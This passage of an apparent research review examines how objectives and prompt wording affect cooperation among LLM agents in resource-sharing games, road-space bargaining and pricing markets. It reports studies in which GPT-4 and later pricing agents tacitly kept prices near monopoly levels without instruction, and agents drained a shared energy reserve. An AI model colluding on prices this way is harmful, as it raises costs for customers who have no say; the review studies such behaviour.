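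Another of o3's notes reads "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." o3 may have misunderstood the task, since senders always keep a copy. The published prompt doesn't include this fact and has an instruction to "transfer" information that others request. An agent could think it would lose the piece, unless it noticed that pieces it had sent were still on its list. Some of o3's withholding may therefore have come from an unclear task description rather than indifference to the group's revenue.

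### Naming the outcome or the actions

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes, keeping the group objective each time:

- A policy instruction, which tells agents to request everything they need from whoever has it, send whatever others request, and submit tasks as soon as they can.
- A sharing bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, or 10% of the value of a task. Since a task needs four pieces, the bonuses for one task could add up to 40% of its value.
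- Hidden revenues, which removes the board that shows what every agent has earned. This version also removes public system messages and the agents' memory of their own private notes.

The table again gives shares of the ceiling.

| Model | No change | Policy instruction | Sharing bonus | Hidden revenues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 80.8% | 79.8% | 79.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 68.5% | 61.7% | 55.0% |
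| o3-mini | 50.4% | 63.1% | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 81.6% | 67.3% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 76.9% | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 36.8% | 33.4% | 31.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 30.8% | 49.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 9.5% | 7.0% | 12.4% |

The policy instruction raised the average for every model and roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's. The agents' objective already called for the actions in the instruction, so much of the shortfall without it seems to have come from agents failing to work out what the objective required.

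A policy instruction works well only if the developer knows which actions are best. In this experiment the researchers did know, and the best actions never changed. But if sending a piece cost $3,000, four pieces would cost $12,000 and earn only $10,000. An agent trying to maximise the system's revenue should then stop sending them, while an agent following the policy instruction would keep sending them and lose the group money.

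The bonus changes the payoffs but not the objective, so even a selfish agent now gains by sharing. It almost tripled o3's output. This makes sense if o3 was bargaining, because the bonus offers a certain reward in place of an uncertain trade. It also makes sense if o3 thought it would lose the pieces it sent, because the bonus would compensate it for them.

Yadav and colleagues argue that the policy instruction helps models that lack competence and the bonus helps models that are unwilling to cooperate. Of the three models they consider unwilling, only o3 gained more from the bonus. GPT-5-mini gained more from the policy instruction, and o3-mini gained about the same from each. The policy instruction includes an order to answer requests, so it could help an unwilling model as well as one that lacks competence.

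They also argue that most models stayed below the ceiling even with the policy instruction because helping brings no private reward. That can't be the main reason Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short, because it reached 99% of the ceiling when software made the requests, and answering them still brought it no private reward.

Hiding revenues more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output, which had been small. It also lowered Claude's output, but Claude's results varied so much that the drop could be due to chance. Yadav and colleagues suggest that some models become less competitive when they can't compare earnings. But the change removed three things at once, and a weak model might perform better with a shorter prompt.

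### Adding a fact about the group

A sentence that appeals to an agent's concern for others can also give it useful information. An early example is in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a simulation called GovSim. In its fishing game, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If the lake starts full, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely.

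Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to the agents' memory to warn them that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. They based it on universalisation, a moral test in which people ask themselves, "What if everybody does that?" In games of at most 12 months, the resource lasted an average of four months longer with the sentence.

The sentence gives agents the sustainable amount, which they would otherwise have to calculate, but it doesn't state a new objective. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing game with three runs per setting in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, and their results suggest that this number mattered. GPT-4o-mini's groups lasted one month without the sentence and all 12 with it. Groups of GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months either way, but the sentence raised each GPT-4o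 agent's total catch from about 71 tons to 116, close to the maximum of 120. Knowing how much they can safely take gives agents a reason to catch more fish if they had been too cautious before, which an appeal to consider others doesn't.

Piatti and colleagues also tested a selfish objective by adding a newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents after three months. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit, with no concern for others. Across GovSim's three resource games, these groups lasted 6.6 months on average, compared with 9.3 without a newcomer. The newcomer also knew nothing about the earlier months, so its selfish objective may not fully explain the difference. These models are long out of date, but the problem of separating the effect of a moral appeal from the effect of the information it contains also applies to newer ones.

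### The total or the worst-off member

A group objective must also specify how to combine the members' payoffs. "Overall revenue" clearly means a sum, but "do what is best for the group" doesn't, and neither does the word "collective" in the strategy prompts of Willis and colleagues. One alternative is to maximise the payoff of whoever ends up worst off:

M = the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

Suppose eight agents earn 200 points each and two lose 100 each, for a total of 1,400. If all ten earned 130 instead, the total would fall to 1,300, but the lowest score would rise from −100 to 130. An agent that maximises W prefers the unequal result, and one that maximises M prefers the equal one.

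In Yadav and colleagues' company, the two objectives hardly conflict, because sharing everything helps all the agents. They conflict sharply in Cleanup, a game in which ten players live between a river and an orchard. Waste builds up in the river, and apples grow back only while the river is clean enough. Players gain 1 point for each apple they collect and lose 1 point each time they clean, so everyone would prefer to pick apples while someone else cleans.

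In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), a model wrote one program to control all ten players. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly rewrote the first model's prompt, helper code and feedback, and kept the changes that improved a score. The score was the group's total in half the runs and the worst-off player's payoff in the other half. The table averages two runs for each combination and gives payoffs for a game of 1,000 steps.

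| Model writing the program | Score to maximise | Average payoff per player | Payoff of the worst-off player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total | 320 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off | 316 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total | 312 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off | 257 | 179 |

When the score was the total, the programs gave some players the permanent job of cleaning, and those players lost points while others collected apples. When the score was the worst-off player's payoff, the players shared the work in all four runs. In three runs they took turns, and in the other they all switched between cleaning and collecting at the same time. Protecting the worst-off player reduced the total by about 1% with Gemini and 18% with Claude, so a developer can't assume that the loss will be small.

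The new objective was only part of what changed. In one of the runs that protected the worst-off player, Opus wrote a prompt that states the objective and explains why permanent cleaners would ruin the score. It then supplies a formula for taking turns:

(player's number + ⌊step / shift length⌋) mod 10 < number of cleaners

With shifts of 50 steps and three cleaners at a time, each player cleans for 300 of the 1,000 steps. The prompt therefore sets a goal and also prescribes how to reach it, so the model writing the program could follow the formula without any reasoning about fairness. Opus's instructions, by contrast, didn't mention taking turns, and it added turn-taking schemes only when its own score depended on the worst-off player. Apart from the choice of score, its instructions were the same in both cases.

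Gallego also tested GEPA, an existing method that rewrites only the prompt and so gives a cleaner comparison. With Gemini, the worst-off player averaged −149 points when GEPA was used to raise the total and 143 when it was used to protect that player. The average payoff also rose, from 134 to 176. With Claude, the worst-off player lost about 150 points with either goal. In one Claude run meant to protect that player, everybody cleaned and nobody ate. Stating clearly how to combine payoffs seems to help only if the model can turn that goal into a workable plan.

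A fairness objective may even help weaker models. With Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model, the players averaged 171 points when the score was the worst-off player's payoff and 87 when it was the total. Each average comes from a single run. Gallego suggests that the fairness objective led Opus towards clear schemes for dividing the work, which the small model could follow.

One program controls all ten players, so no player has to trust the others to take their turn. The experiment shows how the choice of group objective affects a central plan, but ten separate agents might not keep to the same rota.

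### A private objective and a shared reserve

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave each agent a private objective and had the agents share a resource. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3, all newer than the models in Yadav and colleagues' study. Four copies of the same model each managed the electricity of one member of an energy community. The prompt told each agent to "maintain your own operational continuity for as long as the run lasts", which meant keeping its own power on and its costs low.

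Each member needs 10 kWh at night and has 7.25 kWh of spare energy from the day, which it can store in its own battery. This leaves a shortfall of 2.75 kWh each, or 11 kWh for the group. An agent can take this from a shared reserve, or switch off up to 3 kWh of non-essential demand. Expensive grid power covers anything still missing. A renewable source refills the reserve every day by

r · S · (1 − S/K)

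where S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity (60 kWh at the start) and r is the rate of renewal. The inflow is greatest when the reserve is half full, at rK/4. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied r so that this peak was above, equal to or below the group's shortfall of 11 kWh.

The agents kept the reserve at a healthy level when the peak inflow was at least 11 kWh, but at 9.17 kWh they emptied or almost emptied it in 29 of 30 runs of 24 rounds each. At that inflow, the group needed to save just 1.83 kWh a night, or about 0.46 kWh per member. If all four agents always took their full shortfall from the reserve, it would run out after about 14 rounds. Grok's groups emptied it after 14.3 rounds on average, so they seem to have shown almost no restraint. Gemini's groups took 17.0 rounds and GPT's took 19.8.

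The agents' private objective may not explain why they drained the reserve. Their prompt included a warning that heavy use would reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, "including you". Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how selfish members would behave if they gave each round γ times the weight of the one before. At γ = 0.95 they preserve the reserve, but at γ = 0.90 they drain it about as badly as the models did. A selfish but patient agent should therefore have saved energy. However, the calculation assumes that the game never ends. The agents knew that it would end but not when, and an agent that expected a short game would have had less reason to save.

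With the same objective, more reasoning helped Gemini but not GPT or Grok. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how far the reserve fell below half full, averaged over the whole run. For Gemini, this shortfall dropped from 46% to 10% at high reasoning effort. Poor planning may therefore explain at least some of the damage.

The experiment had no version with a group objective, so it can't show whether one would have saved the reserve. A direct test would keep the rules and warnings but replace the private objective with one to maximise the total for all four members. If the agents still drained the reserve, another version could tell them how much each can safely take, since such information seems to have helped in GovSim.

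## Aggressive and fair agents bargaining over road space

In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two agents negotiate how to divide a road's width, whereas the members of the energy community drew on their reserve without discussing how much each would take. One agent represents all the autonomous vehicles (AVs) on the road, the other represents all the human-driven vehicles (HVs), and each claims a share of the width. Both run on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model that Google released in 2025.

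The idea comes from traffic theory, where two kinds of vehicle can sometimes both go faster if they keep to separate parts of the road. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, trained simulated AVs to maximise only their own speed, and found that both kinds of vehicle still ended up better off. Zhou and colleagues' experiment shows how a small model bargains when its prompt calls for aggression or fairness, but it doesn't test that result because its payoffs leave out speed.

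### The rules of the negotiation

A negotiation has up to five rounds. In each round, the agents take turns writing two numbers between 0 and 1. The private bid is the share an agent is really aiming for, and its opponent never sees this number. The public bid is the share the agent claims openly, and it is sent with a message. The agent that goes first is chosen at random, and the order stays the same in every round.

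If the two public bids add up to 1 or less, the talks end and each side gets what it claimed. Any unclaimed road stays unused. If the bids add up to more than 1, the agents play another round. If the fifth round also fails, a fallback rule divides the whole road in proportion to the traffic on each side.

Delay is costly. A share p obtained in round t is worth

p × 0.9^(t − 1)

so anything obtained in the fifth round, including the fallback, keeps only 0.656 of its value.

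Under these rules, a selfish agent should settle early. If both sides have equal traffic, the fallback would give each of them 0.5, which is worth only 0.328 at the start. The agent that moves second should therefore accept any share above 0.328 straight away, and an agent that moves first and knows this can claim about 0.67. Two selfish agents that calculated well would agree in the first round and use the whole road.

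The aggressive agents often failed to do this. In one published negotiation, the AV side had a traffic density of 0.7 and the HV side 0.2. The AV agent first claimed 0.85 of the road and lowered its claim by 0.05 each round. The HV agent first claimed 0.30 and raised its claim by 0.05 each round, so the total stayed at 1.15 throughout. In the last round the HV agent, moving second, could see that 0.35 of the road was free, but it claimed 0.50. The talks failed, and the fallback gave it 0.22.

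That agent's objective was to get as much road as possible, but its role header also described HVs as "willing to bargain aggressively". This phrase describes how to bargain, so it is partly a policy instruction, and here it seems to have worked against the objective. GPT-3.5's selfish characters made a similar mistake when they defected against partners that would have rewarded cooperation.

### Four pairings of objectives

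Zhou and colleagues gave each agent either an aggressive prompt with a selfish objective or a fair prompt with the objective of reaching a division "fair to both" sides, making four pairings. They did not test a system-level objective or a prompt without an objective.

They ran each pairing with and without a paragraph of traffic knowledge. The paragraph explains that traffic slows as a road fills up, and that human drivers need larger safety gaps, so HVs usually need more road than the same number of AVs. Each side's traffic density ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, with a combined density of at most 1, which gives 45 traffic states. They ran three trials of each combination, so 45 states, four pairings and two knowledge conditions gave 1,080 trials in total.

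| Pairing | Agreement, knowledge on | Average rounds, knowledge on | Agreement, knowledge off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31.85% | 3.77 | 29.63% |
| Only the HV agent fair | 54.81% | 2.82 | 70.37% |
| Only the AV agent fair | 83.70% | 1.77 | 85.93% |
| Both fair | 99.26% | 1.10 | 100% |

The range from about 32% to 99% is large, but it reflects the joint effect of the header and the objective, because these prompts change both together. Separating their effects would require testing each header with each objective.

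Most agreements came in the first round, rather than through the gradual narrowing of differences that the averages in the middle column suggest. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), a companion paper with the same design and matching agreement rates, reports 4,958 turns in all. The 330 failed negotiations took 3,300 of these, which leaves 1,658 turns for 750 agreements, or just over one two-turn round each. At least 671 of the agreements must therefore have come in the first round, so the objectives seem to matter mainly through the opening claims.

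This also affects how to interpret the companion paper's finding on escalation, which it defines as an agent raising its claim after its opponent has pressured or dismissed it. Escalation occurred in all 330 failed negotiations and in only 20 of the 750 agreements. But an agent can't raise its claim before the second round, and at most 79 agreements lasted that long. At least a quarter of those involved escalation. Zhou and colleagues warn that longer talks leave more room for escalation and that the comparison doesn't show that escalation causes failure.

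Agreement depended on traffic as well as on the agents' objectives. When both agents were aggressive and had the traffic knowledge, they agreed in 1 of 15 trials with equal densities and 42 of 120 with unequal ones. This may be because unequal traffic makes an unequal split of the road obvious, whereas agents with equal traffic can each find reasons to claim more than half.

### The road that nobody claims

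An allocation is Pareto efficient if no one can gain without someone else losing. Strictly, an agreement that leaves any road unclaimed is not Pareto efficient, but Zhou and colleagues count an agreement as efficient if the two sides together claim more than 80% of the road.

Fair pairs agreed much more often than aggressive pairs, but their agreements wasted more road space on average. When both agents were fair and had the traffic knowledge, 134 of 135 trials ended in agreement, but only 98 passed the utilisation test (72.59% of all trials). Aggressive pairs reached 43 agreements, but 42 of these passed, and on average they used 96% of the road.

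The other side doesn't receive the road that an agent leaves unclaimed, so the waste isn't generous in any useful sense. The agent that moves second has already seen its opponent's claim and could take the exact remainder without reducing the opponent's share. It should do so whatever positive weight it puts on the opponent's payoff. An agent that dislikes having more than its opponent might hold back, but a modest claim may also just look fair to the model. The models that paid into a pool at zero risk also gave up something without benefiting anyone.

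How serious the waste is depends on how results are judged. Overall, fair pairs passed the utilisation test 98 times and aggressive pairs 42 times. But aggressive pairs used slightly more of the physical road than their agreements suggest, because the fallback leaves no space unused and failure to agree causes delay instead.

Adding up both sides' discounted shares lets us compare failed negotiations with unused road. Each failed negotiation is worth 0.656 and each of the aggressive pairs' early agreements a little under 0.96, so aggressive pairs average about 0.75. Fair pairs do better than this if their agreements use more than about 76% of the road on average, which they probably do, since nearly three-quarters of those agreements use more than 80%. Fairness therefore probably still helps by this measure, but the agreement rate alone would make it look like an almost complete solution.

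When agents bargain over a price, an agreeable agent doesn't lose the gains from a deal but may give them to the other side. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had Gemini 3.6 Flash play both buyer and seller of second-hand goods. When the agents bargained in English and the seller needed cash quickly, buyers prompted to be cooperative closed 35 of 36 deals and paid, on average, a price 75% of the way from their own target to the seller's. Headstrong buyers closed 18 of 34 deals but paid a price only 32% of the way. Buyers therefore face a trade-off between making a deal and getting good terms, and the right balance depends on how badly they need the item.

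*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in an older model, GPT-4o-mini, across more than 120,000 negotiations using prompts that people had written for a competition. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals but claimed less value in each. Among newer models, agreement rates are a poor measure of negotiating ability. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), 12 of 13 models reached a deal in at least 93% of the cases where one was possible, but among those at 97% or above, scores for the value captured ranged from 0.52 to 0.69.

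### Does it matter which side is fair?

With traffic knowledge on, the agents reached agreement in 113 of 135 trials when only the AV agent was fair, and in 74 of 135 when only the HV agent was fair. Zhou and colleagues infer from this gap of 28.89 percentage points that the effect of a fair objective depends on which kind of vehicle the agent represents.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If all the trials were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 points either way. But trials in the same traffic state may resemble each other. Eom and Khandwekar handle a similar problem by treating their 12 scenarios, rather than their 430 negotiations, as the independent units. Counting each of the 45 traffic states only once widens the margin to about 18 points, which still leaves the gap well above zero.

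The wording of the prompts is a more serious problem. Zhou and colleagues print the exact strings and point out that the wording varies between conditions, when they could have tidied it up for publication. Their openness makes it possible to compare the two one-sided conditions line by line:

| Part of the prompt | Only the AV agent fair | Only the HV agent fair |
|---|---|---|
| Fair agent's header | "AVs value fairness and are generally less aggressive in bargaining" | "Human drivers value fairness and are generally less aggressive in bargaining" |
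| Fair agent's objective | A division "fair to both" | A division "fair to both" |
| Aggressive agent's header | "self-interested, assertive, and willing to bargain aggressively" | "self-interested and aggressive, trying to get as much road share as possible" |
| Aggressive agent's objective | "as much road share as possible" for HVs | "as much road share as possible" |
| What the aggressive agent may do to the other side | "even if this reduces the road share available to" AVs | "even if this harms" HVs |

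The fair agents' prompts are almost the same, except that one refers to "human drivers" instead of vehicles. The aggressive agents' prompts differ more. When the HV agent is fair, the selfish objective appears twice in its opponent's prompt, in the header and in the objective itself. That prompt also allows the opponent to harm the other side, which goes further than taking some of its road.

Both changes could make the aggressive AV agent claim more, which would help explain the lower agreement rate in that condition. But this is a guess. The word "harms" might instead make a model trained to avoid harm more careful, in which case the wording would make the difference between the roles look smaller than it is.

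Other experiments give mixed results on how much such edits matter. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reports that, in two social dilemmas, the wording of a line suggesting a default choice had more effect than the choice of model. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) found that wording changed GPT-4.1's behaviour by less than one point in a set of one-shot games. In the same paper, changing both the wording and the position of text about repeated play raised cooperation from 0 of 40 cases to 37 of 40.

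The inconsistency affects only one of the four pairings, the one in which only the HV agent is fair. When both agents are aggressive, the AV agent has the milder "reduces" wording, and the HV agent has the same prompt as when only the AV agent is fair. Making the AV agent fair therefore changes only that agent's prompt, and agreement rises from 31.85% to 83.70%. Making the HV agent fair as well changes only the HV agent's prompt, and agreement reaches 99.26%. But making the HV agent fair while the AV agent stays aggressive changes both prompts, so the rise from 31.85% to 54.81% may understate or overstate the effect of the HV agent's fairness.

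### What the traffic text adds

Removing the traffic-knowledge text reduces the gap between the two one-sided conditions from 28.89 to 15.56 points. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the fair HV agent, whose negotiations succeeded in 95 of 135 trials without the text and 74 with it. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the HV agent, when given the text, cited safety gaps and slow human reactions to justify a larger share.

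Dividing the road by need is a reasonable way to be fair. Suppose there are twice as many AVs as HVs. Dividing the road by number of vehicles gives the HVs a third of it. If each HV needs 1.5 times as much space as an AV, dividing by need gives them 1.5 / (2 + 1.5), or about 43%. An HV agent that believes the traffic text can ask for 43% in good faith, but an aggressive opponent will probably not leave it that much. A fair AV agent given the same text has a reason to ask for less, which makes agreement easier.

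The text also reduced waste between two fair agents. With it, 72.59% of their trials passed the utilisation test, compared with 56.30% without it. This may be because an agent claims more of its share when it has an argument for it.

There were too few trials to be sure how much the gap shrank. The difference between 28.89 and 15.56 is 13.33 points, and its margin of error is about 14 points even if all the trials were independent, so it is just within the range that chance could explain. The change in the fair HV agent's own results is better evidence that the text mattered.

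The results by traffic state show where the remaining gap comes from. If the vehicle's role made no difference, a fair agent with less traffic than its opponent should reach agreement equally often whether it represents the AV or the HV. Each pair below, rearranged from Zhou and colleagues' figures, gives the agreement rate when only the AV agent is fair, then when only the HV agent is fair.

| Traffic on the fair agent's side | Knowledge on | Knowledge off |
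|---|---|---|
| Less than the opponent's | 85% / 48% | 90% / 58% |
| Equal | 60% / 47% | 60% / 60% |
| More than the opponent's | 88% / 63% | 88% / 85% |

Without the traffic text, the gap almost disappears except where the fair side has less traffic. The condition that stands out pairs an aggressive AV agent that has most of the traffic with a fair HV agent that has little. The AV agent has both the strongest argument for a large share and the harsher wording. This could explain the pattern, but so could ideas about autonomous and human drivers that the model may have picked up in training.

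### Conditions that would settle it

The problem is easiest to see as a grid of agreement rates with traffic knowledge on:

| Aggressive opponent's wording | Only the AV agent fair | Only the HV agent fair |
|---|---|---|
| "reduces the road share available to" | 83.70% | Not run |
| "harms" | Not run | 54.81% |

The two filled cells differ in both role and wording. The most useful extra condition is the top-right cell, which pairs a fair HV agent with the aggressive AV prompt that Zhou and colleagues used when both sides were aggressive. If agreement there were about 84%, the harsher wording would account for the gap. If it stayed near 55%, the wording would have made little difference to an aggressive AV agent. A rate in between would mean that role and wording each explain part of the gap, but 135 trials would leave a margin of at least 8 points around that rate, so more repetitions would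 help.

The bottom-left cell would show whether the harsher wording has the same effect on an aggressive HV agent. Both new cells should use the full header and objective from the matching condition, and all the fair headers should name the vehicles the same way. Also running the grid without the traffic text would show whether the wording matters more when the agents have less to argue about.

Even a complete grid would not explain why the role matters, if it does. Calling the two sides "group A" and "group B" would remove the model's associations with human and autonomous drivers. The traffic text could then give group A the greater need for space in half of the trials and group B in the other half. If the fair agent's success depended only on which group needed more space, the asymmetry would come from the information in the prompt, and a developer could change it by editing the task description.

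## Commercial agents told how hard to compete

Cooperation between competing sellers can be harmful, and is sometimes illegal. When two sellers agree to compete less, they raise prices for their customers, who have no say in the agreement. By contrast, two agents that agree on how to share a road can both gain without hurting anyone else. An agent with a selfish objective can also end up cooperating with its competitors if it plans far enough ahead.

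Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and it kept notes from one period to the next. The agents couldn't send each other messages, and nothing in their prompts suggested colluding. GPT-4 is long out of date, but later studies have borrowed heavily from this design.

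Each unit costs 1 to make. Seller 1 sells

100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units per period, where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The agents know the cost but not this formula. If both sellers charge 1.47, neither can gain by changing only its own price, so economists treat this as the competitive price. The monopoly price, which gives the two sellers the highest total profit, is 1.92. The formula gives these profits per period:

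| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

For the sellers this is a social dilemma in which undercutting counts as defection. For the customers, mutual defection is the good outcome.

### The same goal with different advice

Fish and colleagues used two prompts, each in 21 runs. In both, they first tell the agent that its top priority is to "maximize the user's profit in the long run". In one, they then repeat that profit is the main goal and add that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the other, they suggest trying "possibly risky or aggressive options" to gather data and point out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

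Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods with the undercutting prompt, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. They were clearly higher with the profit prompt, exceeding 1.92 in some runs, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

The objective was the same in both prompts, so it can't explain the gap. The advice differed in several ways at once, including how much to experiment and when to settle on a price. Fish and colleagues checked whether the remark about lower prices gave agents new information. They asked fresh agents with each prompt whether undercutting usually sells more, and the answer was yes 20 times out of 20. The remark may still have mattered as a reminder.

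Their auction experiment is a better test of reminders, because its two prompts differ in a single clause. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item that is worth the same to both. One prompt includes a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments and higher profits when the agent wins, and the other includes a reminder that higher bids are more likely to win. Both statements are obviously true, but agents given the first earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, while those given the second earned 0.6%. The choice of reminder seems to have caused this difference, though there were only 12 runs per prompt.

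### Fear of a price war

The advice may have worked by changing the agents' written plans. Agents given the profit prompt wrote more about keeping prices steady, and those given the undercutting prompt wrote more about undercutting. To test whether such plans affect prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent choose its price again. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that alone can't explain effects in opposite directions.

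Fish and colleagues say the agents' behaviour is consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, in which each seller answers a price cut with a cut of its own. But the punishments were mild. Under the profit prompt, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was associated with a cut of about 0.01 in the next period, and their estimates imply a response of only about 0.02 even to a permanent cut. Against a rival that responds so weakly, a seller that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.70 would earn about 39 per period instead of 33.8. The high prices therefore seem to depend more on agents not trying to undercut each other than on any real penalty for doing so.

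When one seller had the profit prompt and the other had the undercutting prompt, the undercutting seller charged less and earned more. A merchant who chooses the profit prompt may therefore do well against others who use it, but badly against one who uses the undercutting prompt.

### Newer models and a ban on collusion

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit prompt with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The average price was 1.79, which is above the competitive price, as it was with GPT-4. They didn't repeat the undercutting prompt, so it's unclear whether a newer model responds as strongly to the advice. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested a similar pair of prompts in markets with three sellers run by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. It found no significant difference between the prompts, but with three runs per prompt it could have missed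 a large one.

An explicit ban has a much stronger effect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), the researchers told agents to avoid collusion without explaining how. Prices fell to between 1.03 and 1.05, about 29% below the competitive level and barely above cost. If demand followed the formula above, a price of 1.044 would leave each seller with a profit of about 2 per period, compared with 22 under competition. The agents overcorrected, since competition law doesn't require sellers to give up nearly all their profit. The lower prices are good for customers in the short run, but a business that added this instruction as a legal precaution could lose a lot of money.

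### This round or the long run

A seller that cares only about today's profit should always undercut a rival that charges 1.92. Patience changes the calculation. Suppose the rival would respond by charging the competitive price for ever. Undercutting then gains about 7.2 once and costs about 11.5 in every later period. If the seller values each period's profit at δ times that of the period before, it should keep the price high when

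11.5 · δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 7.2

which holds for any δ above about 0.39. Only a very impatient seller would undercut.

Fish and colleagues tried to make agents less patient by adding to the undercutting prompt that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". They expected rational agents to lower their prices, but the average price barely moved, at 1.685 with the sentence and 1.689 without it. The sentence doesn't specify how strong the preference is, so an agent with a discount factor (δ) of 0.99 would satisfy it and could keep charging as much as before. The agents' plans mentioned price wars more often with the sentence, perhaps because it drew attention to the future.

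Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, changed the horizon much more sharply. They used Google's Gemini Pro in two games. One is a Cournot game, a standard model in which competitors choose quantities instead of prices. With two agents, agent 1's payoff in one of their runs was

x₁ · (15 − x₁ − x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two quantities. Selfish agents that ignore the future choose 5 each and get 25. If both hold back to 3.75, they get about 28.1 each, but either could then raise its own payoff to 31.6 by going up to 5.625.

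Agents told to maximise their payoff "for THIS round only" ended up at the selfish outcome, as the theory predicts. Agents told to maximise their total payoff over all rounds recognised that the game was repeated but changed their choices slowly, and the result depended on their random opening moves. When the prompt didn't state a time horizon, the agents' play was unstable and varied a lot between models.

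In the run with the payoffs above, both agents started at 5. The first dropped to 4, the second followed a round later, and by round 5 both were at 3.75. Yao and colleagues describe this with a weight on the other agent's payoff, like a in the cooperative formula, and this weight rose from 0 to 1 over those five rounds. Cooperation faded near the end of the game, and in the last round the agent they tracked made its best selfish move. They call this a decay of altruism. But an agent that gave its partner's payoff full weight would have held back in the last round too, so a simpler reading is that the agent was selfish throughout and held back only while doing so could benefit it in later rounds.

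Agents cooperated most clearly in the other game, where they bid for shares of a resource. If both value the whole resource at 2, selfish agents bid 0.5 each, get half the resource, worth 1, and keep 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each but keep 0.9. The objective was again the long-run total, but the prompt also explained that lower bids would benefit everybody. It advised agents to signal with a low bid, match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one. Because the prompt supplied this strategy, the result shows that Gemini can carry out a cooperative plan, but gives little evidence about the effect of the long-run objective itself.

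Yao and colleagues count the low bids as the best result for social welfare, but their total leaves out whoever collects the bids, whose income falls from 1 to 0.2. The bidders' entire gain comes from that loss, much as high prices benefit sellers at their customers' expense.

### Negotiating styles that people chose themselves

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a marketplace in which agents traded its employees' belongings. *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each interview became the system prompt for that employee's agent. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting the employees, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

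Some people wanted friendly agents because they would be dealing with colleagues. Others wanted tough negotiators, and one asked his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and decide who had asked for an aggressive agent, then compared the two groups' results.

Anthropic also varied the model. It ran the real market and three simulated copies with the same people and items. In two of the four markets, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The table compares the effects of the model and the instructions. The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% intervals calculated from Anthropic's p-values.

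| Change | Chance that an item sells | Price a seller gets | Price a buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive instructions | +5.2 points (−8 to +18) | +$0.95 (−$0.8 to +$2.7) | +$0.56 (−$3.3 to +$4.5) |
| Opus instead of Haiku | +6.6 points (−0.2 to +13.5) | +$2.68 (+$0.3 to +$5.1) | −$2.45 (−$4.4 to −$0.5) |

Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effects. The choice of model had two significant effects on price, both fairly large compared with the median price of $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. One seller's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

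The ranges don't quite support Anthropic's conclusion that model quality mattered much more than the instructions. For the chance of a sale, the two estimates are nearly the same. For buyers, aggression could have saved as much as $3.3 per item, more than the estimated benefit of having Opus. If we treat the estimates as independent, the gaps between the two rows are all small enough to be due to chance. The non-significant results are compatible with no effect, but also with effects that a buyer would care about.

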